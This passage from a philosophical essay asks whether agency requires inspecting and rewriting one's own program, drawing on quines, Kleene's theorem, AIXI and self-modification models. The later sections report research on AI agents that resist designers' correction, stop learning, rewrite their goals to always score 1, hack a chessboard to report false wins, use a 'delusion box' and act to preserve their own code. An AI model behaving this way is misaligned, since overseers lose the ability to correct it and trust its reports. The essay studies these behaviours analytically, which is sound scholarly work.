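In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks what would happen if a system could modify even the part of itself that modifies the other parts. Perrier thinks that something must stay the same during any modification, because otherwise there would be no definite thing whose changes one could track. The example is John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which copies a description of itself without rewriting that description during the copying.

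Perrier represents the configurations of a system as vectors, and uses three operators that act on them. U updates the system, D tells its parts apart, and R builds the system's self-model out of the distinctions that D draws. Each part has a projector Π, an operator that picks out that part and discards the rest. A part survives an update if picking it out and then updating gives the same result as updating and then picking it out:

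UΠ = ΠU

In weak self-modification, there is some feature that U, D and R all preserve in this sense, and it can serve as the system's identity. In strong self-modification, U disturbs every part that D distinguishes. Perrier proves that the disturbance normally spreads to the self-model, because UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. Unless those terms cancel, the description the system forms of itself after an update differs from the updated version of its old description. Perrier concludes that such a system has no unconditional identity over time, and that whether it is still the same system depends on which features one chooses to hold fixed.

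The formal condition seems too easy to meet. For the flag mower at the fence, the two parts can be "flag at 0" and "flag at 1", which swap when the mower meets the fence. If the flag is at 0, picking out "flag at 0" and then updating gives "flag at 1", while updating first and then picking out "flag at 0" gives nothing. The same goes for the other part, so on a literal reading a one-bit switch counts as strong self-modification, although nobody would worry about whether it was still the same mower. The condition becomes interesting only if D really is how a system recognises itself, which the algebra can't establish.

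Perrier's informal point is more persuasive. For ordinary software, people settle from outside whether a new version is the same program, using version histories and installation records. A robot that could rewrite its goals, its self-model and its tests for whether a new version was still itself might have nothing left inside it that could settle the question. This is a problem for the view that more rewriting always means more agency. According to Step 1, an agent controls its conduct, and a system that does so over time presumably has to last from one decision to the next.

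Perrier judges that no existing system goes that far. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own policies and some of the machinery that selects among them, and Promptbreeder rewrites the prompts that produce and evaluate its later prompts, but part of each system stays fixed. *Dalek* (2026) describes a machine that can rewrite its components, rebuild damaged ones and pass changes on to its offspring. It restores itself to a target set before the repair began, and the choice of what to change still comes from outside. A working system can therefore be able to carry out a rewrite without being able to decide on one, like the robot that installed whatever patch was waiting for it on Sundays.

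### Where the equivalence stops

The construction shows that a rewriting machine and a fixed one can take the same actions after the same histories, but not that they are equally fast. Everitt and colleagues mention self-modifications that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same, referring to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. A delivery robot that could replace a slow route search with a quick one might choose its turn before the junction rather than after it. If the robot's observations include the time, this difference in speed is also a difference in behaviour.

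Memory is a more serious obstacle to imitating a self-rewriting program with a fixed one. A program of n rewritable bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so a fixed program with a separate branch for each form, as in the flag mower, would need 2ⁿ branches. The mower needs only two, but imitating a program with 20 rewritable bits would take 1,048,576 branches, and imitating one with 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰¹, far more than anyone could build. An engineer could avoid this by writing a short fixed program that reads the n bits and carries them out as instructions, but those bits would then effectively be a program that the machine can change.

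So a machine with fixed code can imitate a rewriting machine with little extra computation only if the contents of its memory can act as a program. The delivery robot's program uses its records only as travel times, so no entry in them could make it choose quiet streets over fast ones. This limitation comes from how the program uses its memory. Putting an interpreter on the same read-only chip and storing the route planner in ordinary memory would remove it.

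The construction also assumes that the hardware keeps computing F. When the Mars rover hits a rock and damages its computer, the hardware itself changes. The equation still holds if m includes the circuits, but F must then describe how they behave when they break, and it eventually becomes the laws of physics. F is still a fixed rule, but it no longer describes the rover in particular. Everitt and colleagues don't need to extend F this way, because they count the crash as a self-modification if it changes the rover's future policy.

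Living things raise a related difficulty. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, object that Ashby's framework describes changes in the state of fixed components, while an organism continually makes and replaces its components. In the biological theories they prefer, the distinction between what operates and what it operates on tends to disappear. This doesn't refute Ashby, since the molecules still obey fixed laws, but it may not be possible to list the variables in m for a bacterium as an engineer can for a lawnmower.

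### Same behaviour, different insides

A defender of step 4 could accept that the two mowers behave identically but argue that agency depends on what happens inside them. The best-known argument of this sort is about intelligence. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that two systems could be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour while only one was intelligent, because they processed information differently.

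Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Even if the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each of ten turns, the list would have to cover 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would always answer sensibly.

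Block extends the example to a robot. If the robot's sensors produce only finitely many distinguishable signals, as a digital camera does, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of signals it might receive in a given time. Such a list would give the robot every behavioural capacity a person has.

Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people designed it. In the lookup machine, the programmers must have thought of every witty reply beforehand. Block compares the lookup machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

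Block's conclusion is contested. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to the argument, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the evidence for this is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One might also doubt how much we can conclude from a machine that nobody could build. If behaviour is what matters, there is no relevant difference between the two mowers.

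Even if Block is right, and the same is true of agency, it doesn't follow that rewriting is the inner difference that matters. The lookup machine could erase, after each exchange, every conversation that can no longer take place. It would then permanently change its own program at every turn without becoming any more intelligent. Block says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps involves applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more about it. A chess program in read-only memory that works out its moves by searching ahead seems closer to having this richness than a table that edits itself. Looking inside may be the right way to tell agents from non-agents, but the ability to rewrite code is probably not the thing to look for.

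### Treating an AI as a fixed policy

Some critics of the usual model of agents also object on practical grounds to describing machines as fixed programs. They argue that people who think of an AI as an unchanging policy end up designing it badly. These designers may assume that they must hand over control at a single moment and solve every difficult problem before then, when they could have built something that people can keep correcting. They may also concentrate on the decision algorithm and neglect the sensors, motors and computers it depends on.

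The critics have similar worries about an AI that thinks of itself this way. It may not foresee that work on its own hardware could change how it makes decisions. It may also be unable to make sense of engineers' attempts to modify it, because it doesn't regard its decision procedure as something anyone could change.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that the construction is wrong. If the engineers' patches count as observations, then the AI's policy already covers what it will do after every possible patch, and in that sense the policy never changes. But an engineer learns almost nothing from this, because any machine that accepts patches will do whatever the patches make it do. Even if a fixed rule exists under some description, the part the engineer is designing doesn't have to be fixed.

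### What "cannot rewrite" can still mean

One version of "cannot rewrite" doesn't depend on where the line between code and state is drawn. At any moment, a system has a way of responding to whatever it observes from then on, and its own operation may later change that way of responding. This version concerns which ways of responding the system can reach.

Both mowers can reach exactly two behaviors, one that starts with a left turn at the next fence and one that starts with a right turn, even though one mower edits a rule and the other flips a bit. The delivery robot can reach an enormous number, one for each set of travel times that would make it drive differently, but it looks for the quickest route in all of them. The robot that installs patches on Sundays can reach any behavior that the depot supplies in a patch, though the depot makes the choice. A robot with an interpreter in read-only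 memory and its planner in ordinary memory could reach any behavior whose program fits in memory, provided that something in its present program would lead it there.

So however we describe it, the delivery robot cannot stop caring about speed without breaking its own hardware. If "alter" in step 4 means reaching other ways of responding, the robot can alter its decision procedure in some respects but not in others. The same is true of people, who can learn to like olives but can't decide to stop feeling pain. A defender who wants to exclude the robot therefore has to say which changes an agent must be able to make, and a change of goals is the obvious candidate. Whichever changes are required, having its program in a read-only chip doesn't count against the robot.

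## What counts as inspecting one's own program

Step 4 requires an agent to inspect its decision procedure as well as alter it. Inspection can give an agent several kinds of information. The delivery robot's makers could give it the text of its program. They could enable it to predict its next turn, or to find out which lines of the program produce that turn. They could also let it monitor its current internal activity, such as how many routes the planner has compared so far.

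Having one of these doesn't guarantee having the next. A robot might store its program as a file that it can send to the depot but can't run, so it can't predict what the program will do at the next junction. A robot with a record of past trips might predict its turns accurately without knowing which line of the program causes any of them. And a robot might know that a certain line sends it home when its battery runs low, but be unable to read the current charge, which only the battery circuit measures. Similarly, a person might know that low blood sugar makes them irritable but not notice that theirs is low.

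### A program that prints itself

One might expect that a program can get hold of its own text only if the machine lets it read the memory where the text sits. In fact it needs no such permission. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. Here is one in the language Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first statement stores a string of 16 characters under the name `s`. The second treats that string as a template, fills it in with the string itself, and prints the result. Python handles the template piece by piece:

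| Piece of the template | What Python prints |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` (insert the string, with quotation marks) | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` |
| `%%` (insert one percent sign) | `%` |
| `s)` | `s)` |

The pieces on the right join to form the whole 31-character program. The program never reads the file or the memory that contains it.

A quine prints its own source code by using a stored string twice, as a template and as the text inserted into it. It can't simply store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program and yet fit inside it. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares the quine to von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which also uses its description twice, as instructions for building a new machine and as something to copy.

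The delivery robot's makers could write its program in this style and put it on the same unreadable chip. The robot could then radio its whole program to the depot, building the text from constants in its instructions.

Whether this would count as inspecting is debatable. If someone adds `;x=1` to the end of the Python program, the new program still prints only the original 31 characters. The quine describes itself correctly only because its author made the two halves match. Similarly, the robot would keep radioing the original text after a fault had changed part of its chip. Its self-model would be accurate when it left the factory, but the robot couldn't detect that the model had become wrong.

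### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do much more with their own text than print it. His second recursion theorem can take this form:

*For any computable f there is a program e that, on input y, computes f(e, y).*

So for any computable function f, there is a program e that computes f(e, y) on input y, where the first argument is the program's own text. To prove this, let fix(q, x) be the text of program q with x already filled in as its first input, which a simple text editor could produce. Let p be a program that computes f(fix(x, x), y) on inputs x and y, and let e be fix(p, p). Running e on y is the same as running p on p and y, so the result is f(fix(p, p), y), which is f(e, y).

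If f(e, y) is e, the theorem yields a quine. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) gives another example, a program that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. The theorem holds even for Turing machines, which have no built-in way to refer to themselves.

*A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) sums up Kleene's theorem by saying that every procedure "might as well use its own source code". The theorem guarantees that the delivery robot's makers could have written a program with access to its own text, but it doesn't give that access to programs that already exist, including the robot's current one.

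### Why having the text isn't enough to predict the output

Some programs can use their own text but can't run it. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* describes a language called FOR, in which nobody can write an interpreter for FOR itself. In such languages, a program must fix the number of repetitions before it starts a loop, so every program stops. If such a language had its own interpreter, a program could use it to compute its own output and then add 1, so its output would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible. Kleene's construction still gives programs in these languages access to their own text, because inserting one text into another needs only simple loops.

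Richer languages do have interpreters, but they face a similar problem. Suppose a predictor P always halts and predicts whether a given program will output 0 or 1 on a given input. Let f(e, y) = 1 − P(e, y). By Kleene's theorem, there is a program e that outputs f(e, y) on every input y, which is the opposite of what P predicts for e. P is therefore wrong about e on every input, even though it has e's complete text.

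The halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, has no general solution for the same reason: e can do the opposite of whatever P forecasts.

These results rule out a method that is right about every program, but a particular program can still be right about itself. A program that prints "I will print 7" and then prints 7 has correctly predicted its own output. The delivery robot could likewise run a copy of its planner in the morning to forecast its afternoon route, as long as it didn't use the forecast to pick a different route.

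A program can also simulate itself for a limited time. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that runs its own text for at most T steps, which the textbook writer Nigel Cutland named "introspection". They need the limit because an unlimited simulation might never finish. Even a program that finishes can't simulate its whole run step by step and do anything else, because each simulated step takes at least one real step. If the delivery robot has 10 seconds before a junction and simulates its processor at a twentieth of normal speed, it can replay only the first half-second of its deliberation.

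The standard theory of ideal reasoning leaves out this difficulty. *Embedded Agency* points out that a Bayesian agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its source code, it should also know its action, which can make it harder to reason about the alternatives. Real agents don't know all the logical consequences of what they know, so they can read their own code and still be unsure what they will do.

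### Knowing the causes, and knowing the current state

Even if the robot can predict that it will take the ring road on Friday, it may not know why. Suppose one rule in its program makes it avoid streets that have recently been slow, another makes it avoid streets with roadworks, and both apply to Mill Street. If the robot deletes either rule alone from a copy of its program and runs the copy, the copy still takes the ring road. A robot that tested one rule at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although deleting both would send it down Mill Street. With ten such rules there are 1,024 combinations to keep or delete, and real programs have far more than ten interacting parts.

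Careful tracing often quickly shows what a program will do, but no method works for all programs. By Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem's undecidability, no procedure can decide from any program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Zhang and colleagues apply this to self-improvement and prove that no general test can determine whether a rewritten program will reach a given level of performance. A robot could therefore read every line of its program and still not know which changes would make it better.

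This matters for step 4, because knowing what a change to the program would do seems much closer to control than having the program's text. The 31-character quine can print its own code, but it doesn't seem to control itself better than a chess program that can't.

A quine's author can prepare a description in advance because the program's text doesn't change, but a system that monitors its working memory has to track contents that keep changing. No finite system can keep a complete and current record of its own state in one of its parts. For example, if a system uses 3 bits of a 10-bit memory to record the state of the whole memory, the record can distinguish only 8 of the 1,024 possible states.

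Partial monitoring is much easier, and even the original delivery robot does some, since its planner reads the recorded travel times. If those times count as part of the program, the robot already inspects some of its decision procedure. So a defender of step 4 must require more than *some* inspection, but requiring complete inspection would exclude every finite agent, including people.

### Why AIXI can't model itself

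More computing power doesn't necessarily help an agent to model itself. AIXI, the mathematical ideal that weighs up all computable environments, has far more computing power than any real machine, but "AIXI is too smart for AIXI to be able to understand it" (Wyeth, 2025, *Unbounded Embedded Agency*). AIXI is uncomputable, because no program could weigh up all those environments, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Adding environments that are harder to compute tends not to help, since an agent that weighs up the longer list is usually harder to compute than anything on it.

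Wyeth describes a case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, where an agent's failure to predict its own actions would matter. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions but doesn't predict them, so a robot designed the same way would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. This is a serious limitation, but the robot is still pursuing a goal and responding to what it sees, so the example supports only the weaker conclusion that self-access adds to agency.

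An obvious remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way that it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI. They considered an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of choices, the predictor doesn't settle on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable, and it isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also proved that the predictor does learn deterministic environments if its probabilities are first rescaled to sum to 1.

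### Reflective oracles

A more thorough remedy uses an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An oracle for the halting problem isn't enough, because machines that consult it can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict one another.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead defines an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle. A machine queries whether the probability that machine M outputs 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

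This permission to answer at random lets the oracle handle a program that does the opposite of what it predicts about itself. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 0.5, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, and q would be 0. If q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and q would be 1. The only consistent value is q = 0.5. M's forecast about itself is then exactly right, but it shows only that M is equally likely to output 0 or 1.

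Fallenstein and colleagues were mainly interested in games. If two programs have each other's source code and each tries to predict the other by running it, both run forever. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. Each program can instead query a reflective oracle about the other without running it. The programs then play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone.

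If AIXI and the environments it considers can consult the same reflective oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than those environments, and one of them can contain an agent like AIXI. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) adds that the best predictor in such a class can use its own forecasts to build more hypotheses in that class.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can approximate some of them with guesses that approach the right answers, although it can never tell how close they are. *Embedded Agency* objects that agents based on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent but agree that this is a serious limitation, and they say it isn't clear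 how such an agent would treat self-improvement. Perhaps an agent that can already compute everything it needs would have little use for faster code.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns about itself by watching what it does. It has beliefs about which environment it is in and separate beliefs about which policy it is following. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely.

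Suppose it starts with two policies that it considers equally likely. One takes the ring road on Fridays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, so it expects to take the ring road with probability 0.6. If it does take it, the weight of the first policy rises to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

and its forecast for the next Friday rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates how well things would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore plans only one step ahead. Because it chooses the best action even when it predicted a different one, its behaviour improves, and it then updates its predictions to match. In experiments with practical approximations, Catt and colleagues found that self-prediction outperformed AIXI's style of planning in three environments and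 matched it in two.

Self-AIXI can predict its own behavior without having the text of its program or knowing which parts of the program produce that behavior. People also learn a lot about themselves this way. Someone who has missed the early train every Monday for a month can predict fairly well whether they will miss it next Monday, even with no theory of why they oversleep.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that its actual policy is among those it considers. This is the old problem of including an agent in its own model. They gave no example of a set of policies that meets the condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using reflective oracles.

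The proof also needs a technical condition about actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth thinks this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 50% chance of choosing to swim, jumping is worth 0.5, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI avoids this problem because it assumes it will carry out its plans. So an agent whose self-model is too pessimistic can do worse than one that doesn't model itself.

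Wyeth tried to prove a clearer result but now marks the theorem as broken. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI act at random a small fraction of the time, which allows a proof that the agent becomes nearly optimal without these assumptions.

It is less clear whether Self-AIXI regards itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from beliefs about the environment. Wyeth replies, in effect, that this separation makes little difference with reflective oracles, since the agent can still approximately learn that it is embedded. He leaves open what would happen if such an agent found and read its own source code.

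### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct argument that self-modification requires inspection. Von Neumann had suggested that machines above a certain level of complexity can build machines at least as complex as themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They conjecture that a system in their formal model can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with an introspective design, one that can recover its own text, simulate itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and produce a modified successor.

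They prove the narrower claim that any system with *complete directed self-modification* can produce its own complete source code. A system has this property if it can work out and carry out any edit to any region of its source while leaving the rest unchanged, and the edited system can still do the same. In their model, a system modifies itself by writing out the full text of its successor, which then runs in its place. The proof applies this to an edit that changes nothing. The successor's text is then the system's own text, so the system must be able to write that out.

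From this they also prove that a finite system with this ability must contain a description of itself and an interpreter that expands it, much as the quine does. They assume that no outsider supplies the code and that the system computes its own edits.

The result about producing one's source depends heavily on how the model represents editing. The argument works for systems that replace themselves with a complete new text, but many computers can also edit a program in place. A robot with ordinary writable memory could replace the contents of a single memory location. It could make an edit that changes nothing by doing nothing, and it could make any other edit without being able to write out the rest of its program.

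Zhang and colleagues' ban on outside help also rules out a hardware instruction that lets a robot read its own code, so their second theorem doesn't cover a robot whose makers wired its memory to be readable. This seems odd if the question is whether the robot can inspect itself, because readable memory is the most obvious way to let it do so.

The theorems also differ from the conjecture in scope, because they are about systems that can change every part of themselves, while the conjecture is about systems that can keep modifying themselves. A robot with its interpreter in read-only memory and its planner in ordinary memory could perhaps improve the planner for years without being able to change the interpreter. Zhang and colleagues do prove that a program with their introspective design can reach any other program through a finite series of rewrites. But in the proof, the program does this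 by working through possible texts in order of length until it holds the right one, which shows what such a program could become but not whether it would improve. They say explicitly that their theorems don't settle whether any existing language model has crossed the threshold.

### Rewriting without inspecting

Many systems can rewrite themselves without inspecting their own code. A robot that installs a patch every Sunday uses code that somebody else wrote. A robot could also overwrite part of its program with random bits. In principle this could produce any program of the right length, but the chance of getting one particular string of 100 bits is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and most of the other strings would probably not run.

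Zhang and colleagues treat blind changes of this kind as degenerative. That is probably right for a single robot scrambling its own memory. But blind changes can be useful when something selects among the results. In von Neumann's scheme, as they describe it, random changes to a machine's description can give its descendants new abilities, and the machines that reproduce best become more common. Living things have evolved in a similar way without inspecting their genes.

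A single robot could use the same method. Suppose it changes one number in its program each Monday, records its average delivery time for the week, and restores the old number if deliveries have become slower. It doesn't read the surrounding code and may never learn what the numbers are for. After a year it has tried 52 changes and kept the ones that seemed to help, which is more like turning the knobs of a plane while watching the altimeter than turning them at random.

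People change many of their habits like this. Someone who notices that they sleep badly after drinking coffee in the evening can stop drinking it then without knowing how caffeine affects the brain. Controlling a decision procedure may require knowing what one's changes will do, but an agent can get some of that knowledge by watching its own conduct. A defender of step 4 would have to explain why the agent must also look at the procedure itself.

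## What an agent would do with the power to rewrite itself

Suppose an agent meets every requirement in step 4, so it can replace its decision procedure with any other and knows what each replacement would do. How much control this adds depends on what the agent would use the power for, and an agent that already has goals may have surprisingly little use for it.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

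In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to improve themselves, but that almost all of them will protect their utility functions from change. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, and the agent ranks them by that number. An agent is more likely to reach a goal if its later versions pursue the same goal, so it will usually judge changing the goal to be a mistake. The delivery robot ranks routes by speed. If it could rewrite itself to prefer quiet streets, it would predict slower deliveries, which are worse by its current ranking. A quicker route search, however, would be worth installing.

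Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Under this argument, an agent can still change its goals if the change serves its present goals. In one example from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a criminal system agrees to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to stay out of prison, where it would achieve even less of what it originally wanted.

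### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into mathematics. In a second version of their model, each action pairs something the agent does to the world with its next utility function instead of its next policy:

aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁)

From then on, the agent acts to maximise whatever utility function it has chosen. An agent that can freely choose its goals can also choose its behaviour, because any ordinary policy is the best one according to some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

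Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

Whether a change is worth making depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues define three ways of doing this:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, π)]
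- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)]

Q is the value of taking action a after history h, E is an expected value, and h′ is the history one step later. V is the value of everything after h′, π is the agent's current policy, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy it would have after the change. The subscript on Vₜ means that the agent still evaluates the future with its current utility function.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores future steps by its current utility function, but it assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it correctly predicts how it would act after modifying itself.

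### A chess program that can edit its own goal

Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which its utility function copies. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step. Counting from the first step after the decision, honest play is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the program types the command, it no longer has any reason to play well, so suppose its rewards fall to 0.1 a step.

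| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of honest play | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Its current one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 is the highest total any utility function can give. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that making this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent in every situation.

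The ignorant agent is indifferent to how it modifies itself. By Theorem 15, it assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it, so it might rewrite itself badly or damage its own circuits without expecting any loss.

The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, since by its present standards the change would cost it 4 of the 5 points it expects. Theorem 16 generalises this. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions just as good as the original policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function. To see why, suppose that a new policy would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation at least some probability, so adopting the new policy has a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same reasoning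 applies again at the next step. (A new policy may still contain terrible responses to histories that can't come about.)

An ideal realistic agent therefore gains nothing from the power to rewrite itself, because its original policy already includes the best response to every history. If the delivery robot had an optimal policy on its read-only chip, making that memory writable wouldn't speed up its deliveries.

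This is awkward for anyone who thinks that an agent must be able to change its goals. The realistic chess program has full ability to do so but never uses it, so it plays exactly as it would if its goal were on a read-only chip. A defender of this view can reply that an unused ability still matters, since someone who stays in a job because they like it is in a different position from someone who can't resign. But the hedonistic program has the same ability and immediately uses it to stop caring about chess, which hardly seems like greater control over its conduct. What each program does with the power depends on how it values the future, which its designers decided.

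The realistic agent also poses problems for its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that if the agent's utility function is meant to change as it learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because trying them usually lowers its expected utility.

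The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on the modifications themselves. This excludes the criminal system, whose jailers respond to its goals, and any agent that rewrites itself to make a promise credible to others. The theorem also leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes, so an agent in this model can't benefit from running faster.

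### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is ideal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents with four kinds of imperfection. An agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

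Only imperfect choice gets worse over time through self-modification. Suppose that an agent's choices are always within ε of the best possible value. If it can rewrite itself, then by step t its expected loss can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the value of everything the agent could still achieve. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 0.82 at step 21. By step 45 it reaches 10, which is all the value the agent could still achieve.

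Because the delivery robot discounts future value, it might install a patch on day 1 that makes it useless from day 45 onwards. The patch destroys up to 10 points of value, but seen from day 1 those points are worth only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the robot's tolerance of 0.1. A robot that couldn't rewrite itself would choose afresh on day 45 and still come within 0.1 of the best result, whereas the patched robot could fall up to 10 points short.

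Errors of knowledge behave differently. An agent whose utility function is off by up to ε at each step loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If instead its beliefs put the probability of any event off by up to 0.01, the bound is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 1.65

This is a large loss from a small error, but the figure is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. An agent that has mistaken beliefs or is too impatient still chooses what it considers best, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse.

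These are worst cases, and a careless agent may do much better. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody steps in to correct it. If discounted value is all that matters, the robot that installs the patch has lost less than 0.1. The loss is serious only if people care as much about day 45 as about day 1 and discount just for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computing.

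Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew how unreliable it was would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but they note that such an agent would make the same sorts of errors when reasoning about its own unreliability.

Tom Schaul argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that fixed structure caps an agent's long-run performance, which suggests that imperfect agents can also gain from the power to rewrite themselves. But he also holds that change counts as improvement only if feedback directs it. In a system closed off from the outside world, that feedback has to come from a stand-in for the real goal, such as a reward function. The agent may learn to exploit this stand-in, and it can't use the feedback to correct the feedback itself.

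The two results are compatible because Schaul describes the best that a modifiable agent could eventually do, while Tětek and colleagues describe the worst. A delivery robot with a slow route search in writable memory could end up much better or much worse than an identical robot with the search in read-only memory. The power to rewrite itself makes a difference to an imperfect agent, but it increases the agent's control only if the agent chooses rewrites well.

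### Code that the environment can change

If an agent's code is a physical part of the world, other parts of the world can change it too. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI whose code is stored in an environment that can read and write it. An outside device runs whatever code is stored there.

They also give the agent a "delusion box", a mechanism that lets it alter its observations before it receives them. An agent that seeks reward can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is greater than

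1/(2 − r)

For the chess program, which expects 0.5 a step, this is 2/3.

A realistic agent can still have this incentive. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem protects the chess program's utility function but not the reward that goes into it, so the program might hack the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau say the same of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

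With unlimited reward available, an agent would mainly act to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the environment can change the code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. The best possible reward-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its original code survives, so it behaves just like an agent built only to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument rather than a theorem, but they expect similar behavior under other reasonable conditions.

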